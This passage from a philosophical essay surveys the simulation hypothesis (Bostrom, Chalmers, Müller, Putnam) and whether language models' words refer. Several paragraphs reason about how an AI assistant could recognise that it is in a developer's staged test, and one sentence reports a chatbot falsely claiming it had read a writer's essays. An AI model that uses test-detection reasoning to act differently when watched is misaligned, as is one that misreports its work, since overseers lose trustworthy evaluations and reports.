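His other, better answer is that evidence against two of the three options supports the remaining one, since he has argued that at least one is true. Suppose a mind treats the options as exclusive and gives each a probability of one third. Humanity then comes close to technological maturity without meeting any serious danger. If the probability of this was 5% given that almost all civilisations perish before maturity, and 50% given either of the other options, the probability that we are simulated rises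 from 33% to about 48%. The figures are invented, but they show how ordinary discoveries could bear on the hypothesis without anyone finding a glitch. Like the large company's letterhead, however, such evidence can't favour a perfect simulation over an identical unsimulated world.

Bostrom also thinks that if a decisive experiment existed, it might be wiser not to perform it. He credits the philosopher Preston Greene with the reason, which is that simulators who want to study how unsimulated civilisations develop would lose interest in one that had discovered it was simulated, and might shut it down. Bostrom thinks philosophical arguments don't carry this risk, because simulated and unsimulated civilisations would both think of them and draw the same conclusions. For the same reason, thinking of such an argument isn't evidence of being in either kind of civilisation.

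### A real world made of bits

Chalmers accepts that nobody can rule out a perfect simulation, but denies that this threatens ordinary beliefs. His view, simulation realism, is that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real. In a reply to critics, Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, lists the key premises of three arguments for it:

- If we are in a simulation, then somebody created our world and its physics is made of bits.
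- Photons are whatever plays the photon role, meaning whatever does the things that physics attributes to photons.
- Physical theories describe the structure of the world, so they are true of anything with that structure.

In a simulation, patterns of bits play the role of photons and have the right structure, so photons exist and consist of bits, as do tables and trees. Bostrom similarly thinks that saying a simulated world isn't "really real" adds no clarity. It would be part of reality, along with the computer that runs it.

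The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that a brain in a vat seems obviously wrong about nearly everything. He thinks experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, which data in a computer don't have. Chalmers replies by distinguishing two kinds of space. Perception seems to present an absolute container that obeys Euclid's geometry, and nothing in a simulation has a place in such a container. But relativity suggests that nothing in an unsimulated world does either, and we still say the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. If ordinary claims about height can be true despite relativity, they can also be true if we discover that space is digital.

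Christopher Peacocke challenges the idea that playing a role is enough. He imagines a world with two dimensions of space in which sounds interact only with other sounds of similar pitch. Pitch then plays part of the role of a third dimension without being one. Chalmers answers that whether pitch counts as a dimension depends on how much of that role it plays. If we discovered that one of our own three dimensions had always been pitch, and that it caused all the usual experiences of distance, we would say that we had learned what this dimension consists of. He concedes that the answer is less clear if pitch plays no part in spatial perception.

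According to simulation realism, the same statements about tables, trees and distances are true in a perfect simulation and in its unsimulated counterpart. The two are still different hypotheses, because only one includes a computer and the people who built it. In a comment on Aaronson's post, a reader who signs as Sabine asks in what sense a world is a simulation, and not just part of reality, if its makers can't interfere with it. Chalmers can reply that it is both, since a simulated world has a different origin even if nobody ever interferes with it.

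Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Simulation Scenarios*, argues that someone who seriously suspects that they are in a simulation should also suspect that hidden agents with unknown motives control their memories and background knowledge. Chalmers thinks that a simulation realist can suspect a simulation without doubting those memories or that knowledge. Godfrey-Smith agrees that this is possible but asks whether there is any reason to do it.

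Simulation realism implies that most ordinary beliefs would be true in a large and faithful simulation, but it gives no reason to think that ours would be large and faithful, which is a serious difficulty. Susan Schneider has suggested that superintelligent AIs might build simulations partly to deceive the inhabitants. Chalmers accepts that such cases raise real doubts, since he is mainly arguing against the idea that we might be wrong about almost everything.

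Bostrom answers part of the worry, the objection that being in a simulation would undermine the evidence for his own argument. If we aren't simulated, our evidence about what computers can do is sound, and the argument goes through. If we are simulated, one of the argument's three options is true anyway. This protects the conclusion that at least one option holds, but it doesn't restore trust in anyone's memory of last week.

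Simulation realism doesn't help an assistant in a scripted office either. A real colleague draws a salary, goes home in the evening and attends meetings, but the script imitates only the messages a colleague sends. However convincing those messages are, "Dana is on leave on Thursday" is false if Dana doesn't exist. A staged test therefore differs from a real office in the very things the assistant has beliefs about.

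### Algorithmic idealism

The physicist Markus Müller goes further than Chalmers in *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026). In his theory, a person or other agent is a "self state", a pattern of information that includes its memories. The same pattern may exist in many places, such as a brain in an unsimulated world and several simulations of that brain. Müller thinks it is a mistake to ask which of them one really is. He considers "I am in base reality" and "I am in a very accurate simulation of it" equally meaningless as statements of fact.

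The remaining question is what an agent will experience next. Müller proposes, as a law of nature, that the probability of each possible next experience depends only on the agent's present self state and equals the probability an ideal method of induction would assign. In one version, these probabilities come from a relative of Solomonoff's prior. Regular patterns in memory will therefore probably continue. The moon is unlikely to vanish and be replaced by a laughing creature who claims to have made the world, however many simulations contain such an event. So Müller rejects Bostrom's inference from "most minds like mine are simulated" to "I am probably simulated".

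According to the theory, if a simulation runs without interference, its inhabitants can equally well regard it as a world of its own, with no computer behind it. Calling it a simulation becomes useful only when information gets in from outside.

Müller's view has some strange consequences. Suppose an operator puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the house of a simulated woman called Charlie. The operator will see Charlie react with amazement. But Charlie's memories gave her no reason to expect a rabbit, so on this view her own experience will probably continue without one. The amazed woman the operator sees is what Müller calls a changeling, a conscious being with Charlie's past but not her likely future. For similar reasons, shutting down a simulation wouldn't generally end the experiences of those inside it.

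The operators of an artificial mind could score its forecasts. Suppose they make ten copies of an assistant, ask each how likely it is to be told that it is in a test, and then tell nine of them that they are. If induction from the assistant's memories gives a probability of 1%, and every copy forecasts 1%, the average squared error is about 0.88. If every copy instead counts the copies and forecasts 90%, the error is 0.09. Müller could reply that the score reflects only what the operators see and that a copy's own experience may go differently, but nobody outside the copy could check this.

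Müller accepts that some of the theory's predictions are private in this way. The defence is that the same theory also makes public predictions, and their success supports the private ones. For instance, the theory predicts that agents will seem to live in a world with simple laws, which physicists normally assume. That would be an attractive unification, but anyone who already expects simple laws makes the same public predictions. The likelihood ratio between the two views is therefore about 1 for those predictions, so their success can't show that Charlie never meets the rabbit.

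### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), argued that we can know we aren't brains in a vat, because a brain in a vat couldn't even have the thought that it was one. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) considers a version for simulations. With the assumptions spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if its use has the right causal connection to things of that kind.
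2. A being that has always lived in a simulation has had such connections only with simulated things, so its word "computer" refers to simulated computers.
3. When this being says "I am in a computer simulation", it means a simulation running on one of those simulated computers. It isn't in one of those, so what it says is false.
4. When an unsimulated being says the same words, they are also false.
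5. So whoever says "I am in a computer simulation" is wrong.

Two of Putnam's examples show why the first premise is less odd than it looks. In the first, which Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) borrow in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ants crawling through sand happen to trace an English sentence. The pattern isn't about anything, because nothing connects it to what the words normally stand for. In the second, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they mean their own liquid, even if neither they nor we know any chemistry.

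Skinner (2018), in *I may be a Brain in a Vat*, objects that even if the sentence is false whoever says it, I still don't know which of the two speakers I am. To get from "this sentence is false" to "I am not in a simulation", I have to know what my own words mean, and that depends on where I am. Kirk Ludwig reports that most critics have made a version of this objection, though he thinks the argument's flaw lies elsewhere. Thomas Nagel concluded that a sceptic who accepts Putnam's theory should say instead that perhaps they can't even think the truth about what they are.

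The second premise is doubtful for simulations. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* points out that "computer simulation" is a generic term, unlike "brain", which refers to a natural kind. Whether something belongs to a natural kind such as water depends on what it is made of, but anything that computes in the right way is a computer. People inside and outside a simulation could therefore mean the same thing by "I am in a computer simulation", and those inside would be right.

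### Whether a language model's words refer

*Brain in a Vat* (2023) compares language models to Putnam's brains, on the grounds that the models learn only statistical patterns in text, with no connection between words and the world. If that were right, a model in a staged test couldn't truly say it was in one.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the comparison overlooks where the text came from. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. He still refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence may refer to Peano for the same reason. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also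 applies this kind of theory to AI, and calls it externalism because what a word is about depends on things outside the speaker's mind.

Their last example is close to a brain in a vat. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen where he exchanges messages. He learns to write "Get me out of here!" Most people would take him to mean the chamber, even though he has never seen it from outside.

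The office assistant is in much the same position as Izzy. The people who wrote its training text used "script", "test" and "simulation" for real scripts, tests and simulations. If the assistant inherits these uses, then "A script is sending my messages" is about the kind of script that may be sending them, and it is true on days when a script is sending them. Putnam's second premise fails because the assistant's words came from outside its environment. But a name that the script made up, such as Dana, has no history of use for a real person, so the assistant can't use it to refer to one.

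Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's words inherit their meaning from human usage. They argue that a speaker's intentions determine which meaning an ambiguous word has. If someone sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", most people would judge the statement false, whatever the listeners assumed. Borrowing a name also requires an intention. Saul Kripke, one of externalism's founders, noted that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that training a model to predict the next piece of text doesn't give it suitable intentions, even implicit ones. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have them, but warn against demanding more of a model than of a child who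 uses words correctly without being able to explain how.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think the dispute about intentions is unnecessary. On their account, social conventions and the mechanics of producing language are enough to give a sentence its ordinary meaning, so a chatbot's sentences can be true or false even if it has no mind. In one of their examples, ChatGPT assured a writer that it had read "every word" of her essays when it had not retrieved them. Anyone who calls that assurance false is taking its words in their normal sense. Researchers do the same when a model says it is in a test and they mark the statement right or wrong.

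Researchers still disagree about whether language models can understand language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, counts 16 logically possible positions on the question, five of which philosophers and scientists have defended.

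None of these positions makes Putnam's conclusion hold for a model in a staged test. If the model's words refer, it can truly say that it is in a staged test. If its outputs are meaningless, then so are both "I am in a simulation" and "I am not in a simulation," and neither can reassure it. People could still learn something from such outputs, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept, and could check them against the operators' records.

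A global simulation is different because the people who wrote the training text are inside it too, so the model can inherit only the meanings their words have. If Putnam is right that simulated people can't talk about computers outside their world, a model that learned language from them can't either, but if "computer" is a generic term, both can. Lem's personoids are in between, since they developed most of their language inside the machine but got their first small vocabulary from the experimenters.

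### Truth without evidence

Realists about truth hold that a claim can be true even if nobody could ever have evidence for it. The number of dinosaurs alive at a given instant 70 million years ago was presumably either odd or even, although we will never learn which from fossils. Physics offers another example in Malament's universes, which look the same to all their inhabitants but differ as wholes.

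In the discussion with Aaronson, Chalmers defended the simulation hypothesis as meaningful. If we ran a simulation, we could say that its inhabitants were in one, and that would be true even if they could never tell. Aaronson wouldn't go so far. He calls a question with no consequences for what to expect or how to live "pre-meaningful", meaning he neither accepts it as meaningful nor rejects it, but is willing to hear an argument.

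Ludwig Wittgenstein warned about this sort of reasoning. We understand "five o'clock here" because we tell the time by the sun's position in the sky. There is no such position on the sun itself, so that meaning doesn't carry over to "five o'clock on the sun." Perhaps "in a simulation" similarly makes sense when we say it about a program on our own computers, but not about everything we know.

The comparison isn't close enough to be decisive. The phrase "five o'clock" depends on a relation that can't exist on the sun, whereas a simulation only requires that a computation produce a world, which can be true whether the speaker is inside or outside that world. An assistant may also be in a scripted office, a simulated city or a simulated planet with simulated people, and in each case someone outside knows whether its surroundings are simulated. It would be strange if the question lost its meaning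 once the simulation included everyone asking it.

Even if the hypothesis is meaningful, it may have no support. Bertrand Russell compared undetectable gods to a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to see. Nobody can prove that the teapot isn't there, but we have good reason to think it very unlikely, because we know how teapots are made and how rarely anyone sends one into space. We have no similar knowledge about the makers of universes, so although a perfect global simulation is also unsupported, we lack good grounds for dismissing it.

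Arguments on either side depend heavily on priors. Godfrey-Smith accepts Chalmers's 10% for the possibility of conscious, humanlike simulations, but thinks the chance that anyone would create the billions needed is well below 1%. On those figures, the probability that most humanlike beings are simulated is below 0.1%, a tenth of what Chalmers thought a sceptic should allow. Aaronson doubts that any simulators of ours would be our descendants. Our descendants' computers would have to fit inside our universe, so the universes they simulated would be smaller than ours. By the same reasoning, anyone simulating us lives in a larger universe and isn't descended from us. Bostrom avoids this problem by supposing that simulators leave out most of the detail, which is plausible only if rendering on demand works.

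Peacocke thinks perception can provide evidence against being in a simulation. When I see a cube, my evidence is that there is a cube in front of me. He rejects simulation realism, so he holds that a simulated person has no such evidence, and that I can therefore know I'm not simulated. Chalmers replies that I can't tell whether I have this evidence or only seem to. The office assistant faces the same problem if 20% of its days are scripted and it reasons every morning that it has a message from a real colleague, so it can't be in a script. It will reason the same way on scripted days. If it always gives the script a probability of zero, its average squared error is 0.2, which is worse than the 0.16 it would get by always saying 20%.

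The four verdicts therefore apply very differently to different hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Meaningless? | Unscientific? | No different from its rival? | Meaningful but unsupported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect global simulation | Only on a strict verification principle | Yes, if the rival is the same world unsimulated | Mostly, for beliefs about the world inside, but only one of the two has a host | Yes, and its probability depends on priors |
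| Imperfect global simulation | No | Not if it predicts a particular flaw | No, since the inhabitants could observe the flaws | So far, since nobody has found a flaw |
| Staged test | No, since the operators know the answer | No, since people can check it from outside | No, since the colleagues may not exist | No, since developers are known to run such tests |
| Unknown creator | No, even if the creator is undetectable | Yes, until someone specifies the creator's aims and powers | No, since either someone made the world or nobody did | Yes for the maker of a universe, but not for the maker of an AI |
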